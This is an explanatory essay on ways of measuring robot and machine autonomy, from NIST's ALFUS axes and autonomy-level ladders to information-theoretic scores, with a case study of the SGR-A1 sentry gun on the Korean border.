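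A sum also fits Antsaklis's explanation better than a product. He says that a driver who takes over on steep hills removes those hills from the uncertainties the cruise control has to handle. On this account, the driver's share and the car's share add up to the whole job, so one should fall as the other rises, but there is no reason to think that their product is fixed.

Even that weaker claim holds only if the surroundings stay the same. The airport train needs hardly any intervention and also meets hardly any uncertainty. Dividing by intervention gives the train a high autonomy score, but multiplying by uncertainty does not. One could repair the formula by asking how much help the train's control system would need in city traffic. The score would then apply to city traffic, and anyone who reports it should say so.

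A commander choosing between robots may need their separate scores for goals and uncertainty, not just the product of the two. Suppose a sentry robot scores 4 for goals and 2 for uncertainty, while a drone scores 2 for goals and 4 for uncertainty. Both have a level of 8. In a place where uncertainty reaches 3, the sentry will fail and the drone will work, although the drone can do only fairly simple things.

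The tie between the two robots also depends on the arbitrary spacing of the scales. Nobody has shown that an uncertainty of 4 is twice an uncertainty of 2, only that it is greater. Squaring all the uncertainty scores preserves their order but gives the sentry 16 and the drone 32. Squaring the goal scores instead reverses those results. The ranking stays the same under any such rescaling only when one robot scores at least as high as the other on both scales.

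A single machine can also have several pairs of scores. A drone might hover in a gale but land on a moving ship only in calm weather. If hovering scores 2 for goals and the gale scores 4 for uncertainty, the product is 8. If landing on the ship scores 5 and calm weather scores 1, the product is 5. Antsaklis would take the higher product, 8, as the drone's maximum level, which doesn't reflect its ability to land on a ship. He also suggests measuring uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. That would make one of the scales less arbitrary, but someone would still have to decide how many points landing on a ship is worth.

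### Keeping the scores apart

A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into the same difficulty. It began in 2003 with people from more than 20 military and civilian organisations, and set out to define levels of autonomy for robots. By the time it published NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), it had renamed its central idea "contextual autonomous capability". The group's example is a washing machine, which needs no human interaction during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous, because its job and surroundings are simple.

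ALFUS therefore has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Each axis combines several measurements. For human independence, these include the share of the mission during which people interact with the robot, the share of the plan they made beforehand, and how detailed their orders are, from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the amount of cooperation with other robots and the need to replan. Environmental complexity covers terrain, obstacles, weather, light and how quickly conditions change.

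Scores run from 0 to 10. On the independence axis, 0 means remote control. A score of around 4 means people interact with the robot 36 to 65 per cent of the time, around 7 means 6 to 35 per cent, and 10 means almost none.

NIST proposed measuring the environment with a "solution ratio", the number of moves open to the robot divided by the number of acceptable ones. In the middle of a large flat field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only one direction in five is clear, the ratio is 5, and if the robot has no acceptable move, it is infinite. NIST gives a railway and a tunnel through rubble the same ratio of 1, because neither offers a wrong turning, but the tunnel is harder to get through. NIST therefore added a separate rating for difficulty, based on things like how much room the robot has on either side.

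To score a whole mission, an assessor splits it into subtasks, scores each one and averages the results. In one of NIST's examples, a subtask of a reconnaissance mission has scores of 6 and 8, with weights of 1 and 1.2, and the combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. This method divides by the number of scores instead of the sum of the weights, so two scores of 10 would give 11 on a ten-point scale. NIST listed the choice of weights among its unsolved problems. It also warned that averages can mislead. For example, the lower score is the one that matters when a robot plans well but perceives its surroundings too poorly to carry out ambitious tactics.

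NIST's working group mostly thought that adding the three axes (mission, environment and independence) into one index would oversimplify. It gave three example profiles, scored in that order, of 5, 5, 5; 2, 5, 8; and 7, 2, 6. Each adds up to 15. Suppose an army needs a robot for a mission that requires 4, 5, 5, a total of 14. The robot with 7, 2, 6 exceeds that total, but it falls three points short on environment and may well get stuck as soon as it leaves the road. Separate scores seem most useful for judging a mission's risk, which NIST suggested grows with the gap between what the mission requires and what the robot has on any axis.

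NIST acknowledged that the axes partly overlap. Adversaries add to the complexity of the mission, while enemy fire and decoys add to the complexity of the environment. NIST also treated satellite positioning as making the environment simpler and jamming as making it more complex. So when a drone loses its satellite signal, its environmental complexity score rises, even if the terrain and weather have not changed. Resource dependence has no axis of its own, so the three scores alone do not show how much the robot relies on satellites.

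It is also debatable whether an environment is complex in itself or only for a particular machine. NIST noted that a large robot can cross a ditch that stops a small one, while the small one can cross a narrow bridge that stops the large one. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, counts noisy sensors, limited computing power and imprecise motors among the things that complicate a machine's interaction with its surroundings. This is a sensible way to describe one machine's difficulties, but it would distort a comparison, because a better camera would make a street simpler for a robot and so lower the robot's score for the environment it can handle. To compare robots, people need to describe the street in terms that do not depend on the robot.

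Müller uses only two of these dimensions, plotting task complexity on the horizontal axis and environmental complexity on the vertical axis. Classical robots, such as those in factories, lie along the bottom because they do complex tasks in simple environments. Animals are at the upper left because they do less complex tasks in very complex environments. Humans adapt to many environments and also manage some complex tasks, although in nearly every ability except higher thinking some animal surpasses them.

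Müller's plot has no numbers and no axis for independence. His point that unpredictable surroundings demand more autonomy holds for a machine working alone, but under remote control the operator can supply the flexibility, as with the bomb-disposal robots that have worked in cluttered streets for decades. It isn't clear whether such a robot belongs at the top or the bottom of the plot. In NIST's scheme, it gets a high score for environment and a low one for independence.

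### Ladders and their critics

The older way of rating autonomy is to place a system on a scale of levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person approves, or carry it out and report afterwards.

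All ten levels describe how work is divided between a person and a computer. Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels assume some capability and specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine. The sentry gun is therefore at the same level in either place. This is a problem only when people read the scale as a measure of what the machine can do, rather than of its independence from other agents.

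The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had paid for, and recommended that the department abandon the levels. According to the board, Sheridan had meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment, but officials had turned them into a development plan, in which each level was harder to build than the one below and a vehicle stayed at one level for its whole mission.

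The Defense Science Board had two objections to this ladder of autonomy levels. First, a machine can be at several levels at once, as when a drone steers itself but a person chooses the target, and this division of work can change during a mission. Second, the ladder draws attention to the computer and away from the people who work with it. Programmes that followed the ladder added functions to a vehicle without asking how the crew and the computer would complete the mission together. The board blamed this for brittle designs, which do well in expected situations and break down in others, and for the extra staff the services needed to fill the gaps.

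It proposed that designers look at a system from three sides. They should ask which tasks belong to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the operator of a single vehicle to the mission commander, and how this division changes during a mission. They should also state what they are giving up, for instance when making a system very precise in familiar situations leaves it less resilient in unfamiliar ones. Antsaklis describes a similar trade-off between performance and robustness. The framework had some influence, since *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, still presented it three years later.

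The board's criticism of ladders as plans for development is convincing. But its alternative is a checklist for designers, and does not help anyone judge which of two machines is more autonomous. The board would probably not have minded, because it thought the department had wasted time and money debating definitions.

Rating schemes have also done badly in practice. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) describes a trial in which researchers applied ten schemes, including ALFUS, to six unmanned aircraft. Only four could classify all six aircraft, and only one could do so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish between an unsupervised aircraft, a supervised one and one that a person flew by remote control.

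People still propose ladders of autonomy levels, mainly because they are easy to explain. Baker and Phillips (2025) regard autonomy as a continuous scale, but in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* they offer a six-level ladder for talking to lawmakers, officials and the public. At level 0 the ground station commands everything, except that the spacecraft can put itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 3 it can act on its own plans for dealing with faults, and at level 5 it sets and carries out its own missions.

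They also add a separate ladder for the ground station. A satellite operator can save a lot of human work by automating the control room without changing the satellite. Two ladders are better than one because this automation does not count as autonomy of the satellite. But neither ladder includes operating conditions, so a satellite that copes only with a quiet orbit could have the same level as one that copes with a crowded orbit.

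### Stating where the machine is meant to work

The scale for driving automation includes operating conditions, at least near the top. A level 4 car drives without anyone ready to take over, but only in certain conditions, while a level 5 car can do so everywhere. Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain. A driverless taxi's domain might be particular streets in one city, at speeds below 70 kilometres an hour, without snow.

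Simpler machines have the same kind of limits. Antsaklis describes an "operating region" within which a system acts safely towards its goal, and says an ordinary cruise control leaves its region when the road gets too steep. Goodrich and colleagues mention an aircraft autopilot that disengages when it can't guarantee the glide path because of bad weather.

A shuttle that circles an airport car park and a taxi that crosses a city at night could both be at level 4. They look equally advanced if judged by level alone, but they operate in very different domains. People who ask whether a machine is autonomous want to know, among other things, how far it acts without a driver, which is its level, and where it can do so, which is its domain.

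A domain, however, describes the conditions a machine is designed for, and the design may be wrong. A maker can include rain in the domain of a car that turns out to drive badly in rain. Antsaklis's set U contains only the uncertainties under which the machine actually reaches its goals, so a test might show that U is smaller than the domain. Conditions also change during a journey. If it starts to snow, the taxi must also be able to detect that it has left its domain and stop safely.

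California tried to measure how well driverless cars perform by asking companies for their disengagement rates, meaning how often the automated system stops driving during tests and a person takes over. Gyagenda and Roth object that these rates ignore how difficult the driving conditions were, so a company can lower its rate by choosing easy routes, quiet times of day and good weather. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A rate for a fixed route in fixed weather would be harder to manipulate.

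### Scores within a stated domain

Gyagenda and Roth's own proposal starts by fixing a task and an operating domain. They then rate the machine in two parts. The level of autonomy depends on which of the necessary capabilities it has, such as detecting objects or planning a path. The degree of autonomy depends on how well it performs them, as measured by reliability and speed of response. For a given capability, reliability is

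C_rel = σ²_ref / σ²_act

where σ²_act is the variance of the machine's errors, a measure of how widely they scatter, and σ²_ref is the largest variance that the task allows. If the actual variance is larger than that, reliability is zero.

Suppose that a road authority allows a variance of 0.04 square metres in a car's position around the middle of its lane. A car whose variance is 0.02 on a dry road has a reliability of 2. In heavy rain its variance rises to 0.05, and its reliability falls to 0. The score depends on the weather as well as the car, and the driving levels and the disengagement rate do not show this dependence.

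The formula ignores constant error because variance measures only scatter, so a car that always drives exactly half a metre too far to the left would have infinite reliability. The score also depends heavily on who sets the requirement. Gyagenda and Roth mention that a standard could require a car to stay within 4 per cent of the lane's width, or only within 20 per cent. If we treat these figures as standard deviations, a car that just meets the strict standard has a reliability of 1 under that standard and 25 under the lax one. This is acceptable as long as everyone uses the same standard, but a manufacturer that sets its own can raise its score by making the standard laxer.

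Goodrich and colleagues instead consider all the courses of events that a robot's program could produce from its possible starting points, and calculate "fulfillment", the share in which the robot reaches its goal in time without help. A thermostat connected to a powerful enough air conditioner always succeeds in keeping a room cool, so its fulfillment for that goal is 1. But it can do very little else, so Goodrich and colleagues measure the range of a machine's possible behaviour separately.

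In one simulation, where fulfillment was low, a robot had to cross a grid of 17 by 17 squares with narrow passages. It moved in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time. The best program under the robot's own scoring rules kept it near the start, because it was too likely to hit a wall in the passages. In a second simulation, where the robot moved as intended 90 per cent of the time, fulfillment was high. But the researchers had also given this robot more time and weighted distant rewards more heavily, so more reliable movement may not explain the whole difference.

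Fulfillment is a share, whereas Antsaklis's definition requires success under every uncertainty in the set. If conditions vary by chance, the share is often more informative. A delivery robot that fails only in fog, on one day in twenty, is still useful because its owner can send a van on foggy days. A sentry robot that fails only in fog has the same score, but an intruder who knows about the fault can wait for a foggy night.

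## Measuring how much of a machine's behaviour its environment determines

Antsaklis's score depends on the goals people set for a machine. Other measures ignore goals and use only a record of what the machine and its surroundings did. From this record, an analyst calculates how well the machine's present state predicts its next one, and how much of that prediction could have been made from the environment instead. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) tentatively proposed two such measures and noted that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare.

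### Information in bits

Both measures use mutual information, a quantity from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss faces two equally likely outcomes, an amount of uncertainty that information theorists call one bit. If a friend who can see the coin reports the result truthfully, no uncertainty remains, so the report carries one bit of information about the coin. If the friend is right only nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the report carries about 0.53 bits, while if the friend just guesses, the report carries no information.

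The general formula is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the coin and the report carry the same amount of information about each other. The number does not show which caused the other. It is zero whenever X never varies, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

### Two scores for autonomy

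Let S be the machine's present state, S_next its next state, and E the present state of the environment. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, give the two measures in this form:

A* = I(S_next; S)

A = I(S_next; S | E)

A* is how well the machine's present state predicts its next one. A is how much the machine's state adds to the prediction once the environment is known. Krakauer and colleagues were looking for a way to recognise living individuals without relying on features such as cell membranes, and they also used a third quantity:

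nC = I(S_next; E | S)

This is how much the environment adds once the machine's state is known.

Autonomy has two scores, A* and A, because the machine and its environment may carry the same information about what happens next. In A*, this shared information is counted as the machine's, and in A it is counted as the environment's. According to Bertschinger and colleagues, A* is appropriate when the machine fully controls its environment, and A works well when the machine cannot influence its environment at all. Their original version of A includes the environment's history as well as its present state.

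### Four machines with two states

Suppose the machine and the environment each have two states, 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss sets the starting state of each. If the environment is random, a new toss sets its state at every step.

| Machine | Environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the environment | Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps its initial state | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combines its state with the environment's by exclusive-or | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
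| Copies the environment | Strictly alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first machine's next state is whatever the environment's coin shows now. The machine's present state doesn't help predict its next state, with or without knowledge of the environment, so both scores are 0.

The second machine never changes state. Its current state fully predicts its next state, and the environment has no effect, so both scores are 1.

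The third machine follows a rule called exclusive-or: it goes to 1 if its own state differs from the environment's and to 0 if they are the same. Someone who knows only that the machine is at 0 cannot predict its next state, because that depends on the coin, so A* is 0. But if the environment is known to be at 1, a machine at 0 will go to 1 and a machine at 1 will go to 0. The machine's own state then determines its next one, so A is 1. In an earlier version of their paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) gave exclusive-or as the standard example of a case in which only the machine and the environment together predict the next state. Bertschinger and colleagues accepted that the result in this case cannot be attributed to either the machine or the environment alone.

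The fourth machine follows the same rule as the first, but its environment alternates between 0 and 1. If the machine is at 0, it has just copied a 0, so the environment must now be at 1 and the machine will go to 1 next. The machine's present state therefore predicts its next state perfectly, and A* is 1. But the environment alone is enough to make the same prediction, so A is 0.

A machine can score low even when nothing outside it determines its behaviour. For example, a machine that tosses its own coin at every step also scores 0 and 0. But its nC is 0, whereas the machine that copies a random environment has an nC of 1.

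### The patrol robot and the beacons

The fourth machine could be a patrol robot at a depot. Beacons signal left and right alternately, with one flash a minute, and the robot turns whichever way the last flash indicated. The beacons determine every move, so the robot's A score is 0, and an intruder who gets control of them can send it wherever he likes. To a guard who watches only the robot, it seems to follow a plan of its own, because it alternates between left and right all night with nobody steering it. Its A* is the highest that a two-state machine can have.

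Although the beacons contribute to the robot's behaviour, nC is also 0 because their flashes are so regular that they add no information to what the robot's own state already implies. Krakauer and colleagues call a system with an nC of 0 informationally closed, and warned in 2014 that such a system need not be causally independent.

If the beacons now flash at random, the robot responds to them exactly as before, but its A* falls from 1 to 0 and its nC rises from 0 to 1. Krakauer and colleagues found the same effect in a less extreme model, where they could adjust how strongly a two-state system responded to its environment. In a random environment, a strong response produced a high nC. When they made the environment keep its state at about 98 per cent of steps, the same response produced a high A* and a low nC. By their formulas, a perfect copying machine would have an A* of about 0.87 in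 that environment. They say that the flow of information from the environment has been "internalized", but nothing inside the system needs to have changed.

A describes the patrol robot better, because it stays at 0 whether the beacons are regular or random. But A can also change with the surroundings. Another robot might obey beacons where there are any and otherwise keep the heading it started with. If that heading was random, the robot's A is 0 on a route with beacons and 1 on a route without them. Both measures therefore give a machine's autonomy only in a particular environment.

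### Prediction and cause

A second patrol robot could turn left and right by its own program while lamps along the fence copy its last move. The record of its turns and the lamps' flashes could be identical to the first robot's. Both robots would then have an A* of 1 and an A of 0, although the first follows the lamps and the second controls them.

Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and proposed a "causal" version of their measure for cases where the analyst knows how the parts interact. In this version, the analyst works out what would happen if someone set the machine's state by hand. Turning the first robot the wrong way doesn't change how it responds to the next flash, so its causal A* is 0. The second robot's next move does change when someone turns it the wrong way, so its causal A* is 1.

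*Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) raises the same difficulty. It rejects mutual information as a measure of how much of its information a system produces itself, because things that merely occur together can look like cause and effect.

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes an alternative called G-autonomy. It measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future made from the past of outside variables. In a simulation of predators and prey, evolution increased the agents' G-autonomy. Despite its name, Granger causality is defined by prediction. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that, for variables with bell-shaped distributions, it is equivalent to transfer entropy, of which nC is a one-step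 form. G-autonomy would not distinguish the two patrol robots either, because any score calculated from the record alone must be the same for both. Distinguishing them requires interfering with a beacon or a robot, or reading the program.

### Where to draw the line and what to record

The scores also depend on what counts as part of the machine. If the owners treat the beacons as part of the patrol robot, nothing relevant is left outside it, and A rises from 0 to 1. Even for the machine that copies random coin tosses, A* rises from 0 to 1 if the coin counts as part of it, because the present toss predicts the machine's next state.

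Krakauer and colleagues proved that A* and A never fall when the boundary widens. A search for the highest-scoring boundary could therefore include everything, so the researchers concluded that precise boundaries would require a penalty for size. There are also many boundaries to try. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, or 1,022 ways for ten variables.

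*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) applied A*, adjusted for group size, to simulated ecosystems. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher adjusted scores than single species. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where no stable populations survived, single species scored highest. The adjustment allows a best group size to be identified, but a different adjustment could favour a different size.

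*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem affects every measurement of agency. One of its examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The paper calls such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong when somebody has a definite question in mind. An army that wants to know whether an enemy could use the beacons to steer its robot has a good reason to count the beacons as part of the surroundings.

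The choice of variables matters just as much. If the analyst records the weather instead of the beacons, the patrol robot's A is 1, because the weather does not help to predict its turns. If the log includes only every second minute, the robot always seems to turn the same way, so there is nothing to predict and both scores are 0. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle of a robot's leg, precision matters too. According to *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015), the mutual information between successive states of a deterministic system grows without limit as the measurements become finer. Two robots' scores are therefore comparable only if the analyst measured both equally finely.

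The freedom to choose E is also useful. Castelfranchi held that a machine is always autonomous from something in particular, and an analyst can set E to be that thing. A then indicates how far the robot acts independently of its operator if E contains only the operator's commands, or of the beacons if E contains only the beacons. A means little unless the analyst also reports what E was.

### Trials with simulated and real robots

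Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, tested these measures on simulated agents that had to follow a path marked with symbols for where to turn. In the easy version, each symbol always meant the same direction. In two harder versions, with two and four symbols, the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent could benefit from working them out and remembering them. The agents' small neural networks evolved in 50 separate runs for each version. All 50 final agents completed every path in the easy version, compared with 31 in the version with two changing symbols and 16 in the version with four.

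Among these successful agents, A was close to 0 bits in the easy version and about 1 bit in the harder ones. Albantakis used the agents' last four sensor readings to represent the environment, and suggests that the extra bit is the agent's memory of what the symbols mean. An agent learns this meaning from its environment, so its A might fall to 0 if the record of readings were longer. Albantakis still thinks that memory should count towards autonomy to some extent, because it frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. Bertschinger (2009) also reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The number of past steps to include seems to depend on the question. For example, a robot that is following orders it remembers from the morning is independent of its commander if we consider only the afternoon, but not if we consider the whole day.

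Within each version of the task, the agents had almost the same A, although their networks were wired quite differently. The causal version of A varied much more. Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave alike and still differ widely in autonomy. The two patrol robots support this, but they behave alike only until someone changes a beacon. If two machines behaved alike in every possible environment, a commander would seem to have little reason to care which had the higher causal score.

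In robots that people interact with, researchers have used a quantity related to A* to generate behaviour rather than to rate autonomy. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a robot with a learning rule designed to increase the mutual information between its past and future sensor readings. This quantity would be zero if the readings never changed, so the rule favours varied but predictable experience and makes the robot explore.

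### What a high score is worth

A machine whose switch has jammed in an unknown position is useless, but it scores 1 and 1, like the second machine in the table. A high A* can even be a weakness in war, because an intruder who sees which way the patrol robot is turning knows what it will do next.

Information also varies in value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, imagine a creature that has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit indicates which of two places contains food, and the other thousand don't affect its survival. To find the useful part, they scramble the information and calculate how much worse the creature does at staying alive. A similar test for a robot would need a standard of success, which depends on the goals that A* and A leave out.

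It is also unclear whether an agent should resist influence from its environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an agent's observations shape its actions (plasticity) and how far its actions shape what it later observes (empowerment). The paper proves that the two can conflict, and suggests that a system is an agent only if it has some of each. The jammed machine has no plasticity, so by this standard it would not be an agent, despite its perfect scores.

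A* and A concern only what predicts a machine's behaviour, so neither shows whether the machine understands what it does or could deserve blame. Bertschinger and colleagues did write that their analysis raises the question of "the responsibility for observed effects", and other researchers have used information theory to measure human responsibility. But if someone used the beacons to send the patrol robot into a crowd, an A of 0 would fit the view that the beacons were steering it without showing whether the person at the controls knew the crowd was there.

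## Prepared environments and sentry robots

The patrol robot at the depot needed beacons to direct it. People can also change the place where a robot works so that even a machine with few abilities succeeds there. Rails do this for an airport train, and a fence can do it for a sentry gun. But the more the place helps, the less we can infer about a machine's own abilities from its record there.

### The ant on the beach

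Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular because the ant turns aside for pebbles and takes steep slopes at an angle. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon suggested that the ant is quite simple, and that its path looks complicated mostly because the beach is complicated. On a table top, the same ant would presumably walk in a straighter line.

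Simon called this an empirical hypothesis. Researchers can test it by checking whether a few simple properties would account for the ant's behavior on this beach or a similar one. The same test works for the sentry gun. A gun with a single if-then rule would fire the same shots on the empty strip, so the real gun's record there is no evidence that it can do anything cleverer.

Anyone who ignores the surroundings will overrate both the ant and the gun on the border strip, because complicated surroundings make the ant's path complicated and simple surroundings let the gun get good results.

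### Building the place around the machine

Factory engineers have long adapted workplaces to suit their robots. According to *Robot Ethics and Models of Robot Environment Interactions* (2011), they first imagine an ideal environment in which the robot would always behave as they want, then make the real one as similar to it as possible. Human workers cause many of the unexpected events in a factory, so engineers often keep people and robots in separate workspaces. For example, a welding arm doesn't need to recognise people if a locked cage keeps them out of its reach.

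The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is a box with racks that hold the plates where the water will hit them, so washing dishes by machine doesn't require a robot that can stand at a sink and pick up a teacup. Floridi thinks that people have been enveloping the world for decades, mostly without realising it, and that this explains much of what machines can now do.

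An operational design domain only states the conditions a machine is designed for, whereas people who build an envelope change the world to provide those conditions. They also take over part of the job. Whoever loads a dishwasher has to scrape the plates and keep wooden spoons out, although nobody lists this among the machine's functions. People who build an envelope also need to know the machine's limits, since an engineer who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can swing may put the cage in the wrong place.

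A factory owner can keep people away from a robot by locking its cage, but an army has much less control over who enters a border zone, and some of those who enter will be trying to defeat its sentry robots.

### A gun for the Korean border

The Demilitarised Zone between North and South Korea is about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, worked with Korea University on a robot to replace some of the soldiers who watch the zone, and had prototypes by 2006. The robot is called the SGR-A1, or sometimes the SGR-1.

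According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the robot has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software, and can spot a target up to two miles (3.2 kilometres) away by day and one mile at night. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the software distinguishes people from animals and objects.

The gun is a light machine gun, which Velez-Green says can engage an intruder from up to 800 metres away. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* reports that the robot can shoot at targets more than two miles away, but this probably confuses the sensors' range with the gun's. The difference between the two ranges affects how much time people have to react. Someone walking at 4 kilometres an hour would take 36 minutes to get from the limit of the robot's vision to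 within range of its gun by day, and 12 minutes at night. Hills and trees would shorten these times, but an operator would often have enough time to look at the video and decide what to do about a lone walker.

The robot can also challenge an intruder aloud. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, it treats anyone entering the zone as a presumed enemy, tries to identify the person by voice recognition and requires an access code. Velez-Green adds that it recognises gestures of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. The manufacturer also offered milder weapons, including rubber bullets and an acoustic device whose tone could make intruders nauseous, according to IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*.

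When the robot detects someone, it alerts a command centre, where an operator can see and speak to the intruder through the robot's video and audio equipment. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that each robot needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. If so, the robot spares soldiers from standing in the cold and being shot at, but it isn't clear that it greatly reduces the number of soldiers needed.

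The SGR-A1 stays where soldiers install it and can only turn and tilt its gun and sensors, so Dumouchel's statement that it "patrols" the zone is misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* points out that a fixed position solves the usual problems of powering a robot and communicating with it. The owners can also inspect the ground in front of a fixed gun in advance, clear the bushes and put up signs, whereas a patrolling robot would have to cope with whatever ground it came to.

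Sources disagree about where the army used the SGR-A1. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) cites a Korean news agency's report that in June 2010 soldiers installed a two-robot unit, costing 400 million won (about $330,000), at a guard post in the central part of the Demilitarized Zone. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the army never fielded the SGR-A1 in the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, but tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq. It had been retired by 2017.

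The armistice is weak evidence, because both Koreas have built guard posts inside the zone since 1963. But a defence ministry spokesman told Agence France-Presse only that the military was testing robots "along the border", and another report from that July placed them just outside the zone's southern edge. So the army probably ran a trial in 2010, in the zone or right next to it, but there is much less evidence of a border lined with robots.

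### Whether it could fire by itself

Several sources describe an automatic mode. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) write in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, that either a soldier or the robot can fire the gun. Hall (2015) writes in *5 weapons that don’t need a human to pull the trigger* that soldiers can switch the robot to automatic. Gibson writes in *Should killer robots be banned?* that Samsung Techwin advertised in 2006 that the robot could detect, question and fire on an intruder without an operator, and later removed the references to autonomy from its website.

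Samsung denied that the robots could fire automatically. Velez-Green quotes a 2007 magazine article in which the company insisted that a person must turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman who said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". IFSEC Global quotes sales literature that calls the product a "remote controlled system". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and would have had reason to report an automatic mode, describes a robot that fires if a human grants the command.

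Velez-Green sees a hint of the automatic mode in a 2007 remark by the head of the Samsung team that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". He takes this to imply that the robot can make that decision, but saying that a human should decide does not imply that the robot could. He also lists many news reports of an automatic mode, though these may have copied one another. His better argument is that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to such a mode. This is a reason to discount the denials, but it is not evidence that the mode existed.

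The early advertising is the best evidence that the robot had an automatic firing mode, though companies do exaggerate to sell their products. Perhaps the designers built or planned one, and the company locked or dropped it after the bad publicity. Adding it would have been a small engineering change, because the robot could already find, follow and aim at a person, and only the signal to fire was missing.

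It is clearer how the army meant to use the robot. Engadget, writing about the 2010 trial, reported that the sensors monitored on their own while people controlled the weapons. Used this way, the SGR-A1 had a human in the loop and was not an autonomous weapon system. If it had an automatic mode, turning that mode on would have made it one without any change to its sensors or to the border.

### What the border contributes

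Lin and colleagues explain that the robot does not have to tell friend from foe because anyone who enters the zone is presumed to be an enemy. Velez-Green calls the zone a "controlled environment" and says Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the robot to identify any human there as an enemy. He accepts that the same rule would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat.

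Such a setting can greatly reduce the share of harmless people among those a gun shoots. Suppose that 100 people enter a border strip and 99 of them are hostile. A gun that shoots everyone it detects will shoot one harmless person. Now suppose that 10,000 people walk down a street and one of them is hostile. The gun above the street has much better software, which correctly classifies 95 per cent of hostile people and 95 per cent of harmless people. On average, it will shoot about 501 people, of whom 500 are harmless. To bring the share of harmless people down to the one in 100 shot on the strip, it would have to misclassify only about one harmless person in a million.

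The people who fenced the strip and put up the warning signs did nearly all the sorting of targets from non-targets before the gun detected anyone. They built what Floridi calls an envelope, an environment adapted to what the robot can do.

The border makes it easier to identify people, but not to detect them. South Korea had already halted one plan to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test that ended in 2007. According to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), the sensors were not good enough to detect refugees or North Korean troops crossing the zone. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that automatic target recognition gets rapidly worse in bad weather and cluttered surroundings.

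It is also doubtful whether anything like 99 per cent of the people in the zone are hostile. Velez-Green writes that there are no civilians in it, but the South Korean village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the zone, and its residents farm there. Refugees have also tried to cross, though most North Koreans who flee go through China, as he notes. StrategyPage (2010) reported in July that the last two North Korean incursions had taken place four years earlier. The most recent intruder it mentions is a South Korean criminal who crossed the zone northwards in 2009 to escape arrest.

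A fence reduces the number of people who enter, but those who still do aren't necessarily enemies. During an invasion, almost everyone coming south would be a soldier. In a quiet year, the few who appear may well be lost or desperate to cross. Applying the same rule on the same strip would therefore lead to very different numbers of mistakes in the two cases.

### Defectors, farmers and soldiers who surrender

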